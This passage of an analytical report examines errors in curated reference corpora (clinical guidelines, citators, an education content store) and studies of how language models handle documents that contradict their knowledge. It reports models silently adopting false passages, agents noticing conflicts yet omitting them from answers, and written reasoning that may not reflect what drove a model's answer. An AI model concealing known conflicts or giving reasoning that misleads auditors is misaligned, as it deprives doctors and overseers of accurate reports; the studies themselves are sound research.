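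All 70 NICE questions had an answer in a single guideline, and the team didn't thoroughly test whether the system would decline a question that NICE doesn't cover. The reference answers also came from NICE, so a mistake in a guideline would have counted as the right answer. The team warns that its system would repeat such a mistake.

### The education content store's 92%

The UK government's press release *Teachers to get more trustworthy AI tech* (28 August 2024) announced a £3 million "content store" of curriculum guidance, lesson plans and pupils' work for companies that build AI tools for schools. It said Department for Education tests had shown that this kind of data raised accuracy to 92%, from 67% "when no targeted data was provided".

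The same two percentages appear in *Use Cases for Generative AI in Education* (Faculty, 2024), a technical report that the department published that day. It describes a prototype that Faculty built to find mistakes in the writing of eight- and nine-year-olds. LanguageTool, a conventional proofreading program, looks for errors first, and then GPT models look for the ones it missed. The prototype matches each error to a requirement of the national curriculum, such as the use of a comma after an opening phrase like "In the morning". A detection counted as accurate only if the prototype found the right place in the sentence and chose the right requirement.

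The test set consisted of 47 sentences, each written by a GPT model to contain one error. LanguageTool alone scored 33%. Adding GPT brought the score to 67%, rewriting the rules that match errors to the curriculum brought it to 85%, and a last round of changes brought it to 92%. Those changes gave GPT fuller definitions and more examples of the curriculum's requirements, and also fixed a fault in how the program located errors. (Counts elsewhere in the report, 30 and 43 sentences out of 47, give 64% and 91%.)

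The press release seems to have compared two stages in the development of one program. The prototype already sorted errors by curriculum requirement at the 67% stage, so it already had some targeted data. Most of the later gain came from better hand-written rules, and only the last seven points came partly from giving the model more curriculum content. The finished prototype missed 41% of the errors in a test on eleven pupils' essays to which engineers had added errors.

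Faculty also tried simpler ways of supplying official text. When its engineers gave GPT the full curriculum, the model usually couldn't match errors to requirements. RAG did badly too. The curriculum doesn't list the mistakes children make, so the search returned passages related to the essay's topic instead. Converting the requirements by hand into short structured entries with examples worked, and it cut processing costs by about 85%. In separate experiments, official guidance on good feedback made no measurable difference to the feedback GPT wrote for teachers and pupils, perhaps because the model had learned enough about feedback in training.

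These results support the case for well-structured data, but they provide little evidence on whether official content makes AI tools more accurate in general. The government has still used them to promote the store. A competition notice on Contracts Finder, its procurement website, cites Faculty's report as showing that "codified content can improve educational performance of AI models", and requires the winners to use the store. The store has since opened to all developers as a public trial. According to the Department for Education's *Advanced Support Programme*, five organisations are testing it between June and December 2026 to gather evidence on how it can best help.

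### Evrópuvefur's archive against the open web

Einarsson and colleagues tested the Evrópuvefur service before it reopened for Iceland's referendum of 29 August 2026 on resuming talks to join the EU. They had no questions from the public yet, so a Gemini model wrote 287 from material that a fact-checking project had collected about the debate. The service answered each question twice, once from a curated corpus of about 670 of its own articles and once from the open web, and people judged the sources as well as the answers.

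The reviewers were three master's students, a doctoral student and an undergraduate, all studying social science at the University of Iceland and all with a background in European affairs. The university paid them about €10 for each answer they reviewed. They made 551 evaluations of 449 answers, 262 from the archive and 187 from the web. They marked each answer on seven yes-or-no criteria, including whether it answered the question, was accurate and could be published with minor edits. They could also flag any source the answer cited.

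Reviewers flagged at least one source in 35% of the web answers (65 of 187) and 6% of the archive answers (16 of 262). These figures measure different problems, so they don't show how the two sets of sources compare in reliability. Reviewers could flag a web page only as untrustworthy or irrelevant, and an archive article only as outdated, because the service's editors had already vetted the archive. They had no label for an archive article that was biased or mistaken, or for a web page that was merely old. They could also see which answers came from the archive, which may have affected their judgement.

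Of the 110 flags on web sources, 87 were for untrustworthiness, most often because reviewers thought a page was partisan or an opinion piece. The model had been prompted to avoid such pages and to prefer a list of trusted sites, but the list had only a weak effect on what it cited. Answers with a flagged source read about as well as the rest, and reviewers were not statistically significantly more likely to find invented facts in them, so a member of the public would have had little reason to suspect the source.

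The archive's main weakness was coverage. Reviewers judged that 48.5% of evaluated archive answers addressed the question, compared with 91.5% of web answers. The archive stops in 2013, and many of the questions were about 2026. In 87% of the evaluations where an archive answer was judged not to address the question, the model had said it didn't have enough information.

When the archive had an answer, it was usually a good one. Among evaluations where the answer addressed the question, 89% of archive answers and 85% of web answers were factually accurate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewers thought 87% of these archive answers were publishable with minor edits, compared with 72% of the web answers. So for every 100 evaluations, the archive produced about 42 publishable answers and 6 that addressed the question but weren't fit to publish, while the web produced about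 66 and 26. A service that wants to help as many people as possible might reasonably choose the web, but one that puts its university's name on every answer might prefer the archive.

The comparison is imprecise. The archive probably answered easier questions on average, since it could answer only those its articles covered. Only 82 of the 449 answers had more than one reviewer, and those reviewers often disagreed about whether an answer was publishable. Two reviewers independently flagged a source in the same answer only six times.

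### Silence and staleness

A curated source can fail a user in four ways:

- **Silence:** the corpus contains nothing that answers the question.
- **Staleness:** an entry was right when the custodian published it, but the facts or rules have changed since.
- **Factual error:** an entry was wrong from the start, whether or not anyone could have known.
- **Misapplication:** an entry is right about its own subject, but the system or the user applies it to a case that it doesn't fit.

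Silence was by far the most common failure in Evrópuvefur's archive. Even for historical questions, 55% of evaluations recorded a failure to answer. Silence does little harm if the model's reply discloses it, because the user can look elsewhere. But Aila can fill gaps in Oak's lessons from the model's built-in knowledge, so a teacher may not notice what the lessons don't cover.

Outdated information is harder to detect. The 6% of archive answers with an outdated source probably understates the problem, because 70% of all archive answers included a statement that the archive lacked information, and an answer with little content has little that can go out of date. For clinical guidelines, Laura Martínez García and colleagues (2014), in *The validity of recommendations from clinical guidelines*, tracked 113 recommendations from Spain's health service against new research. About one in five was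 out of date after three years. NICE's guidelines take so long to write that some of their recommendations may start to go out of date soon after publication.

### Medical practices that didn't work

Factual errors in medicine are often discovered when a large trial finds that a common treatment is no better than what it replaced. Vinay Prasad, an American oncologist, and others call this a medical reversal. It differs from advice going out of date because in most cases the treatment never worked, and only the evidence has changed. A committee that recommended it may have judged sensibly at the time, but patients still got a treatment that didn't help them.

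*A Decade of Reversal* (Prasad et al., 2013) examined ten years of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found 363 articles that tested an established practice. Of these, 146 (40%) contradicted the practice and 138 (38%) supported it. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam et al., 2019) extended the search to two other leading journals, counting only randomised trials. It found 1,644 trials of established practices, of which 396 (24%) were reversals. Independent systematic reviews confirmed just over half of the reversals, and the rest had an inconclusive review or none.

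National guidelines recommended tight thigh-length stockings after a stroke to prevent blood clots in the legs. A trial published in 2009 assigned about 2,500 patients to wear them or go without. Clots appeared in 10% of the patients with stockings and 10.5% of those without, and the patients with stockings had more side effects.

The 24% figure is not the chance that a guideline is wrong, because researchers tend to run trials of practices they already doubt, top journals are more likely to publish surprising results, and many established practices don't appear in any guideline. The rate also varies by field. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices in cancer journals from 2009 to 2018, or 13%.

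Counting changes in the guidelines themselves gives a much lower figure. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* examined 129 guidelines with at least two editions between 1990 and 2019. It found only 11 cases in which a later edition advised against something an earlier one had recommended and offered no replacement. This definition is strict and counts only errors that a later committee recognised. Many treatments never get a second test. *Reproducibility of Published Randomized Controlled Trial Results in Cardiovascular Surgery* cites a review by Niven and colleagues of 158 intensive-care practices, which found that researchers had tried to reproduce the original result for only 66. For 56% of those, the new result was inconsistent with the old one.

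The true error rate for guideline recommendations is therefore unknown. It is presumably lower than the reversal rates in trials, which overrepresent doubtful practices, and higher than the rate at which committees reverse themselves. It must also differ a good deal between recommendations based on several large trials and those based on a panel's opinion.

### Beta-blockers before surgery

Beta-blockers slow the heart and lower blood pressure. In 2009 the European Society of Cardiology recommended starting them before surgery in some patients at risk of heart trouble. Much of the supporting evidence came from a series of Dutch trials called DECREASE, led by Don Poldermans, who also chaired the committee that wrote the guideline. The first trial had 112 high-risk patients. Within 30 days, 34% of those on standard care had a heart attack or died of heart disease, compared with 3.4% of those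 on a beta-blocker.

POISE, a much larger trial published in 2008, had already produced contrary results. In it, 8,351 patients received either metoprolol or a placebo. The drug prevented some heart attacks, but 3.1% of the patients who took it died, compared with 2.3% of those given the placebo, and strokes were about twice as common with the drug. The committee knew about POISE and still recommended beta-blockers, but it advised starting at a low dose at least a week before the operation, whereas POISE had started patients on a high dose a few hours before.

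Poldermans's employer, Erasmus Medical Center, dismissed him in November 2011 for breaches of research integrity. He acknowledged mistakes but said they were unintentional. In 2013, Sonia Bouri and colleagues reported that, across nine trials from outside the DECREASE series with 10,529 patients, starting beta-blockers before surgery raised the risk of death by 27%, with a confidence interval of 1% to 60%. That August, European and American cardiology societies said doctors shouldn't routinely start the drugs before surgery, and they issued revised guidelines a year later. An AI system that answered from the 2009 guideline in 2012 would have relied on a text whose main evidence was already in serious doubt.

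Nobody knows how many people died as a result. In early 2014 two of Bouri's co-authors, Graham Cole and Darrel Francis, suggested in the *European Heart Journal* that the guideline might have caused as many as 800,000 deaths in Europe over five years. The journal took the article down soon after posting it. Such an estimate is the extra risk of death multiplied by the number of patients who received the drug because of the guideline, and both numbers are very uncertain. About four-fifths of the pooled patients came from POISE, so its high starting dose may account for much of the extra risk. Many surgeons never followed the guideline. The 800,000 is best read as an upper estimate, though even a small fraction of that many deaths would be a disaster.

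Unreliable trials reach guidelines fairly often. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) started from 1,330 retracted trials. They found 847 systematic reviews that had included the trials' results, and recalculated 3,902 pooled estimates without them. The estimated effect changed direction in 8.4% of cases and gained or lost statistical significance in 16%. The retracted trials had seriously distorted the conclusions of 68 reviews, and 157 guideline documents had used those reviews. Not all 157 necessarily gave bad advice, since a guideline usually draws on other evidence too. But deleting a retracted trial from a corpus wouldn't remove its effect on the reviews and guidelines in the same corpus.

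### How often legal citators miss bad law

Citators, whose editors judge whether a case is still good law, make mistakes too. Paul Hellyer, a law librarian, tested the three main American ones in *Evaluating Shepard's, KeyCite, and BCite for Case Validation Accuracy* (2018). Shepard's belongs to Lexis, KeyCite to Westlaw and BCite to Bloomberg Law. Hellyer took 357 pairs of cases in which at least one citator reported that the later case had treated the earlier one negatively, then read the cases to see which citators were right.

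The three agreed in only about 15% of the pairs on whether there had been negative treatment. Shepard's and KeyCite each missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative treatments, and BCite more than two-thirds. Hellyer's method couldn't find a negative treatment that all three had missed, so the true error rates could be higher. But many of the errors concerned milder criticism that leaves the earlier case in force, and the companies have had eight years to improve.

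These error rates are much higher than those for guidelines, but the task is harder because judges seldom say plainly which earlier cases they are undermining. An AI system that relies on one citator to filter out bad law would still cite some of it. Comparing two citators would catch more, because their mistakes often differ, but few small developers could afford both.

### The right text for the wrong case

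A source can be misapplied even when it contains no mistake. Herrera-Perez and colleagues give the example of sertraline and mirtazapine, common antidepressants that doctors prescribe for older people. Guidelines recommended mirtazapine as a first choice for depression at any age. In a trial published in 2011, neither drug did better than a placebo in people with both depression and Alzheimer's disease. The recommendation may well be right for most people with depression and wrong for this group, whose depression may have a different cause.

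The problem comes up constantly with patients who have several illnesses, because committees usually write about one illness at a time. Siobhan Dumbreck and colleagues (2015) compared twelve NICE guidelines in the *BMJ*. They found 133 potentially serious interactions between drugs recommended in the type 2 diabetes guideline and drugs recommended in the other eleven. The guidelines mentioned few of them. A RAG system could retrieve the right passage from each of two guidelines, report both accurately and still suggest a dangerous combination. The test by Lewis and colleagues would not have exposed this, because each question needed only one guideline.

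The unsafe answers in that test were a milder form of misapplication. If an answer omits one of a recommendation's conditions, a doctor may apply the recommendation to a patient the committee meant to exclude.

Legal research tools can cite a real case for something it doesn't say. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford University put about 200 questions to LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters tools that search professionally edited databases. Between 17% and 33% of the answers were false or cited a source that didn't support them. The companies have since replaced the models, so today's rates are probably lower, but the study shows that tools can give poor answers even when they draw on a good corpus.

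### When everyone makes the same mistake

An average error rate also leaves out how the errors are distributed. Suppose 1,000 clinicians face the same yes-or-no question about a treatment. If each decides alone, with an independent 5% chance of being wrong, about 50 will be wrong. If they all follow a reference entry that has a 2% chance of being wrong, the expected number falls to 20, but they will all be right or all be wrong together. There is a 98% chance that nobody is wrong and a 2% chance that all 1,000 are.

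| | Each clinician decides alone | All follow one entry |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number wrong | 50 | 20 |
| Usual outcome | Between 36 and 64 wrong | Nobody wrong, or all 1,000 |
| Chance that any one patient gets the wrong answer | 5% | 2% |
| Chance that at least two of three clinicians are wrong | 0.7% | 2% |

A patient who sees only one clinician is better off if that clinician follows the entry. But if the patient can get three opinions and go with the majority, it is better for the clinicians to think for themselves, because the majority will be wrong only if at least two of them make the same mistake. If all three follow the same entry, the second and third opinions add nothing.

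Shared errors are also harder to discover. If 50 of 1,000 clinicians treat a condition differently, somebody will probably notice and ask why, but if all 1,000 follow a wrong entry, there is no disagreement to investigate, and the mistake may last until a new trial exposes it. The risk of an error also grows with the number of entries in a corpus. If 100 independent entries each have a 2% chance of being wrong, there is an 87% chance that at least one is wrong.

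Such an error would come to light even if only a small share of clinicians kept deciding for themselves. If 900 followed the entry and 100 didn't, the expected number of mistakes would rise only from 20 to 23. About 5 of the 100 would disagree with the entry when it was right, compared with about 95 when it was wrong, so anyone who collected their decisions would easily notice the error.

Real clinicians are less independent than the ones in this example. They learn from the same textbooks and attend the same conferences, and many of them believed in giving beta-blockers to surgical patients before any AI system could recommend it. A shared corpus adds to a correlation that already exists. Consulting a second AI system may not help much, even if a different company built it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared hundreds of models and found that on one set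 of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Giving both models the same corpus would probably make them agree even more often.

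## What models do when the corpus contradicts what they know

Wrong entries last longer when nobody challenges them, and an AI system could in principle do so. A model trained on later research could warn a doctor that the 2009 advice on beta-blockers before surgery no longer holds, even if it receives only the 2009 guideline. Whether models do this depends on how they handle knowledge conflict, in which a supplied document contradicts the model's built-in knowledge or another supplied document.

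To create a conflict with built-in knowledge, researchers first ask the model a question without any document and record its answer. They then write or alter a passage to support a different answer, show it to the model with the same question, and count how often the model gives each answer. The model's first answer has to be stable, because otherwise there is no built-in knowledge for the passage to contradict. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, count an answer as built-in knowledge only if the model gives it however they word the question and also rejects the alternative. They also vary how believable the contradicting passage is. For example, if a model attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder from an asteroid impact, a plausible passage attributes them to Mars's gravity and an implausible one to a dance party.

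Researchers can most easily isolate a conflict between two documents when the model knows nothing about the subject. They can invent a person, write two tables that give her different dates of birth, and see which date the model picks. In a real corpus, one of the conflicting documents usually agrees with what the model learned in training, so the other contradicts both that document and the model's own knowledge.

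### Why earlier experiments disagreed

Early results conflicted. Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models kept the answer they had learned in training about 47% of the time when a passage contradicted it. Jian Xie and colleagues later found that models switched to the passage's answer about 96% of the time. ClashEval, a 2024 benchmark, measured how models' choices varied with the quality of the evidence.

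Jeripity Venkata (2026) argues in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* that the experiments put models in different situations. Longpre's team replaced one name with another in an existing passage, so the rest of the passage still fitted the original name. Xie's team used fluent passages that supported the wrong answer throughout. That is a reasonable explanation of the gap, but Jeripity Venkata didn't test it by giving the same models both types of passage.

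The new experiments tested two other differences: whether the model had already given its own answer, and what it was instructed to use. Each of the 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, was paired with a single sentence that stated a wrong answer. The table shows the share of questions on which the model gave that wrong answer. The last two columns cover only 100 of the questions.

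| Model | Sentence shown with the question | Sentence shown after the model had answered | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 100% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 100% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 100% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 100% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 100% | 51% |

The instructions made the most difference. The prompt used for the last column also warned that the document might contain errors, and the Claude, GPT and Gemini models then nearly always ignored the document. When the models had already answered, GPT-5.5 switched to the wrong answer on 95% of questions about obscure subjects but 71% of questions about famous ones. Gemini switched about 95% of the time for both obscure and famous subjects.

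Some of this switching did no harm, because the models often didn't know the answer. Without a document, they got between 40% (DeepSeek) and 62% (GPT-5.5) of the questions right. But they also gave up correct answers. In a version where a single message reminded the model of its earlier answer, GPT-5.5 switched to the wrong one on 98% of the questions it had got right unaided. But a person who puts a sentence in front of a question may well want the model to use it, and the plain prompt didn't say otherwise, so the first column is best read as a default that developers can change.

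Custodians of reference sources depend on models following the corpus by default, even when it contradicts what the models learned in training. When NICE revises a recommendation, a hospital wants its assistant to follow the new text rather than the version the model learned. But if the new text contains a misprint, the same default leads the assistant to pass the error on to the doctor.

### When instructions don't settle it

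*Task Matters* found that instructions were less effective when a passage contradicted what the model knew. It tested five small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. When told to answer from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 gave its original answer 89.2% of the time if the passage agreed with it, 71.8% if the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% if the contradiction was plausible. GPT-5.2 also drew on its own knowledge when told to use only the passage. Its accuracy on that task was about 31 points lower with an implausible contradiction than with a passage it agreed with.

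GPT-5.5 did much better than this in Jeripity Venkata's experiment. It is a newer model, but the materials also differed. The plausible passages in *Task Matters* come from collections of questions with more than one acceptable answer, whereas Jeripity Venkata used one bare sentence about a simple fact and warned the model that the sentence might be wrong. A clinical guideline is more like the *Task Matters* passages, since it gives evidence and often deals with a disputed question.

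Sun and colleagues also tried adding an explanation of why the passage differed from the model's view. This made models rely on the passage more, but simply repeating the passage worked about as well or better.

Built-in knowledge can also distort grading in faithfulness benchmarks that use language models as judges. A model can lose points for repeating an error in its source, even though these tests are designed to reward that. In one example, a passage recommended putting motor oil on a sore tooth, and the model under test repeated the advice. GPT-4o, acting as judge, marked the answer wrong because the advice was harmful, although its task was only to check the answer against a reference. On 50 examples, its agreement with human graders was 0.79, compared with 0.90 among the human graders, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

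### The cost of checking the document

A developer could tell the model to check every passage against its own knowledge. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of doing this. They paired 2,250 questions with accurate passages and had a language model make an altered copy of each passage, for example by swapping a name or shifting a date. Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered from both versions.

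With ordinary RAG, the model answered 84.9% of questions correctly from the sound passages and 63.0% from the altered ones. Instructing it to override a passage that conflicted with established facts raised accuracy on the altered passages to 73.5%. A five-step procedure raised it to 78.1%: the model writes down the answer that the passage implies, writes down its own answer, compares them, finds the claim responsible for any difference and then decides. But the procedure lowered accuracy on the sound passages to 67.2%, presumably because the model overruled some that were correct.

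The procedure raises accuracy by about 15 points when the passage is wrong and lowers it by about 18 when the passage is right. It would produce more right answers overall only if more than about 54% of the passages were wrong, and no respectable guideline or textbook has an error rate near that. The simpler instruction may be better if it lowers accuracy less on sound passages.

Checking helps most when the system retrieves only false information. Chen and colleagues took 500 questions about common misconceptions, such as whether cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, and supplied the misconception as the only evidence. Ordinary RAG answered 15.0% correctly, and the five-step procedure answered 62.0% correctly. Chen and colleagues didn't run the same questions without a passage, so it is unclear how many the model would have got right on its own.

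The five steps don't necessarily record why a model rejected a page. The researchers tested this by inserting a statement into the model's written reasoning that there was no conflict and that it would trust the passage. Gemini's accuracy on altered passages fell from 78.1% to 28.0%, so its answers apparently depended on the written reasoning. The accuracy of three Claude models changed by only a few points, although the procedure had improved their answers too. An auditor who relied on a Claude model's written comparison could therefore be misled about what determined the answer.

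### Adopting an error without telling the user

A model can be useful without overruling a document, by following it and adding that other evidence disagrees, so that a doctor or teacher can check. *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested how often Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro do this. Most of the team works at Faculty, which built the Department for Education's prototype for finding mistakes in pupils' writing. The researchers kept only questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document, so each model had the relevant knowledge.

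In a multiple-choice test, every question came with a passage that supported a wrong option, and the models had to give a short justification and a letter. Only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict. The most common failure was silent adoption, in which the model gave the passage's wrong answer without mentioning the conflict. Less often, mainly with Gemini and Qwen, the model mentioned the conflict and gave the wrong answer anyway.

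GPT-5.4 reported conflicts most often. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek mentioned conflicts considerably more often in their reasoning, the working text a model writes before its reply, than in the justification meant for the user. Chat services often hide the reasoning, so many users would never see the warning. Claude raised conflicts more often in the justification than in its reasoning.

The team then used 86 questions on health, psychology and economics to build more realistic tasks. One concerns a man with a stab wound to the chest, swollen neck veins and no audible heartbeat. He needs a doctor to drain blood from the sac around his heart, but the false document recommends draining the space around the lungs. The user asks the model to use this document either to expand personal study notes or to update an emergency department's protocol.

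Claude Sonnet 5 refused such high-stakes requests more often than the other models did. GPT-5.4 more often carried out the task but corrected the false claim. The remaining three were about as willing to write the error into an official document as into private notes. A hospital that switched from one of these models to another could therefore change how many errors in its corpus reach staff, even if the corpus stayed the same.

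Models flagged nearly all of the least plausible erroneous documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible. This is partly circular, because the same five models rated the plausibility, and a model is unlikely to flag a document it rated as plausible. But the models had answered the underlying questions correctly, so they could have flagged the errors. The result is discouraging for curated corpora, because errors that survive a committee's review are likely to be plausible.

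Luo and colleagues gave the models no standing instructions, so a request to report conflicts might have helped. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tried such a request on agents, which are programs that let a model search, run code and take many steps before it answers. They tested five combinations of agent software and model on questions where the model held a confident but wrong belief. Another language model read the logs and judged whether the agent had recognised a conflict along the way, and whether it expressed any doubt when its final answer was wrong.

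An agent can recognise a conflict early and still leave it out of its answer. Running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code scored 90% for recognising conflicts on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches. The measure penalises both misses and false alarms. None of the agent's wrong final answers on that test admitted uncertainty.

The researchers then added a short instruction to consider other readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts. With it, an agent running a GPT-5 model expressed doubt in 60.7% of its wrong answers on MoNaCo, a set of questions that require reading many documents, up from 1.6%. Its accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%. By a rough calculation, its wrong answers with no expressed doubt fell from 69 to 30 per 100 questions. A hospital might accept lower accuracy in return for fewer unflagged errors, unless the agent also started to express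 doubt about right answers, because staff would then learn to ignore the warnings.

Some of the results rest on very few cases. On GAIA, another test, Claude Code faced only 11 conflict questions and got two wrong, so its 50% rate of admitting doubt there means it did so in one of those two answers. The judging also matched the majority view of three human raters on only 72% of a sample of final answers.

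### When two documents disagree

If two supplied documents contradict each other, the model may use their sources to choose between them. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) isolated this effect in *Whose Facts Win?* by inventing both the facts and the sources. They created 7,440 pairs of equally believable descriptions of 373 fictional people, buildings, products and other entities, with each pair conflicting on one detail, such as a date of birth or a headquarters.

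The researchers presented each description as a small table and attributed it to an invented government agency (such as a civil registry), an invented newspaper, a named person or a social media user. Thirteen open-weight models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families then answered a question about the disputed detail by choosing A or B.

The researchers didn't simply count the choices, because a model may favour the first table or the letter A. They compared the probability that the model gave to an answer with and without the sources:

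source preference = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, with no sources named)

If a model gives answer A a probability of 50% without sources, and 65% when a government agency backs A and a social media user backs B, its preference for the agency on that pair is 15 percentage points. The researchers showed the model every pair in both orders and averaged this figure over all pairs.

All thirteen models preferred information with a named source to information without one. The combined ranking put government first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Eleven models preferred both government and newspapers to both individuals and social media users. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, while a person's academic title, age or sex had a weak effect.

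Most models rarely chose the option to mark a question unanswerable, even though nothing in the tables could settle it. Models' direct answers about which source was more credible did not reliably predict which source they favoured when choosing between tables. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the two preferences were opposite.

Repeating a table could reverse the models' ranking of sources. When two social media users supplied identical tables and a government agency supplied a conflicting one, every model sided with the users. Two independent sources can reasonably outweigh one, but the models were responding mainly to repeated text and much less to the number of sources. They also sided with a single user whose table appeared twice, yet still favoured the government when both users were named above a single table. The average shift in preference was 34 points for two users with separate tables,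 30 for one user's table shown twice, and 6 for two users sharing a table.

RAG systems can easily produce this kind of repetition. If five leaflets in a hospital's corpus quote an old dose and only the revised guideline gives the new one, a search may return the old dose several times and the new one once. Deleting exact duplicates would help only a little, because each leaflet probably words the dose differently.

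Telling models to judge the sources and disregard repetition weakened its effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Further training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on 1,500 pairs to respond the same way whether or not a table appeared twice. This training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by 78% when the conflicting sources were a government agency and a social media user.

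The thirteen models are fairly small and old by current standards, and they had to answer without reasoning first, so newer systems may behave differently. The preference for government can also be slight. In the Gemma model before the extra training, it was 3.4 points over social media users. Because the facts were invented, the experiment shows which source the models favour but not whether favouring it makes their answers more accurate.

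The invented agencies had names that made their status obvious. Real websites are harder to judge, as Yao and colleagues found when they tested five open-weight models on AuthorityBench, which ranks sites by the links they receive. Given only the names of two sites, the best models picked the higher-ranked one about 99% of the time when the sites were far apart in the ranking, but no model did much better than guessing when they were close together. Adding text from the pages raised the best score on close pairs to 84% but usually made the models worse at ranking longer lists. The models were much better at ranking films and basketball players by fame than at ranking songs.

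On the benchmark's yes-or-no questions, filtering web pages by authority made a large difference. Qwen3-14B, one of the five models, answered 58% correctly when given all ten pages retrieved for each question. Keeping only the page it considered most relevant lowered this to 52%, since a false page can be just as relevant as a true one. Keeping only the page from the source it considered most authoritative raised it to 77%. However, the questions came from topics on which obscure sites often spread misinformation, which favours filtering by authority. This filtering doesn't help when two conflicting pages both come from respected bodies.

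### Conflicts between real guidelines

Respected medical bodies sometimes contradict each other. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that answers from a library of clinical guidance. When its developers examined answers that had failed a faithfulness check, they found 16 cases in which two retrieved passages gave conflicting advice. One handbook recommends repeating a dose of emergency contraception if the woman vomits within three hours, but the World Health Organization (WHO) recommends repeating it only if she vomits within two. One WHO document defines the active phase of labour as starting when the cervix has opened to 4 centimetres, and another uses 5.

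When two passages in the corpus contradict each other, a model can fail a faithfulness check whichever one it follows, because the other contradicts its answer. The WHO changed its threshold for active labour to 5 centimetres in 2018, so the documents' dates probably explain their disagreement about that threshold. But a nurse couldn't use the dates to decide whether two hours or three is the better rule for emergency contraception.

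National bodies can also disagree about the evidence itself. NICE dropped graded exercise therapy for chronic fatigue syndrome in 2021, but IQWiG, the German institute that assesses medical treatments, took a different position. *ARCagent* (2026) compares two systems' answers about the therapy. Grok-4.20, a general model from xAI, answered that major guidelines don't recommend it, which agrees with NICE but omits the disagreement. ARCagent, the paper's own system, retrieved both documents and reported both positions with their sources. The system's developers chose this single example. ARCagent also relies partly on a registry of known conflicts, so whoever maintains the registry helps decide which disagreements a doctor hears about.

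Other medical tests add false claims to realistic text. Luo and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Hongjian Zhou and others presented false medical claims either as official guidance or as someone's own assertion. The label changed how often the claims misled the models. This test is closer to a hospital assistant's work than a question about a film director, but the researchers still chose the error and knew the right answer.

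Many of the other experiments have the same limitation. They use invented facts, altered passages or multiple-choice questions, so following the document counts as a mistake by design. In a well-kept corpus, the document is usually right and the model's memory is more likely to be out of date. So even if models often adopt false claims in the laboratory, that can't show how often an assistant would mislead a doctor, which also depends on how often the guideline is wrong and whether the doctor would catch the error.

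Statutes would need a different test, and none of the experiments described here used them. When a valid statute contradicts what a model learned in training, following the statute is correct regardless of the model's confidence. A useful test would mix current statutes with repealed ones and check whether the model identifies which are in force.

Models can also know a guideline and fail to apply it. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) tested models on published recommendations in multi-turn conversations. They recognised a guideline's content far more reliably than they applied it, and the gap was wider for 6,632 recommendations that the researchers classed as critical to safety. A model may therefore depart from a guideline without disagreeing with it, so a hospital that treated every departure as a sign of a possible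 error in the guideline would investigate many guidelines that were correct.

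## When a corpus is captured

A corpus is captured when an interest controls it and bends it away from the purpose for which others rely on it. The interest can be a company, a minister or a group of volunteers with a cause, and it may not break any rule. A hospital that reports a mistake in a guideline assumes that the committee wants to get the medicine right, which may not be true if the guideline has been captured.

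One rough test of capture is whether a custodian with the same evidence and no stake in the result would have written much the same text. If so, nobody has captured the text, even if it is wrong. ACIP made an honest error when it recommended RotaShield in 1999. It relied on the trials it had, and it withdrew the recommendation later that year after reports of harm.

Elected officials can also change a text without capturing it. The UK government's decision to let NICE pay more for a year of healthy life was an open choice about public money, and it misled nobody who wanted to know what the health service would fund. Even a legislature that rewrites a tax law to please its donors doesn't make a legal database wrong, because the new text is the law. But while an elected government can decide who gets a free vaccine, winning an election gives it no authority over facts such as what the vaccine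 does to the body.

Someone who captures a corpus uses the custodian's own powers, whereas an outsider who tampers with it, by breaking into a database or planting a false document, has no authority over the text.

### Opioid makers and the World Health Organization

In 2011 the WHO published guidance on national policies for controlled medicines, and in 2012 it published guidelines on persisting pain in children with medical illnesses. In 2019 two members of the US Congress, the Democrat Katherine Clark and the Republican Hal Rogers, accused Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, of shaping both. *Clark, Rogers release report exposing Purdue Pharma’s corrupting influence* (Office of Katherine Clark, 2019) alleges that Purdue created and funded front organisations, which took part in research that the WHO then relied on.

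The Washington Post's *Congressional report* adds that, according to Clark and Rogers, the International Association for the Study of Pain helped fund the development of the two documents. The Guardian's *Purdue Pharma accused of ‘corrupting’ WHO to boost global opioid sales* (2019) reports that the association had received money from opioid makers, including Mundipharma. Purdue's owners also owned Mundipharma, which sold painkillers outside the United States.

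Clark and Rogers relied partly on the similarity between the WHO's text and Purdue's marketing. The WHO's 2011 guidance repeated a claim that fewer than 1% of patients become dependent on opioids. That figure looks much too low for patients with long-term pain. In a 2015 review, Kevin Vowles and colleagues estimated that 8% to 12% of these patients were addicted, though the WHO couldn't have used that review in 2011.

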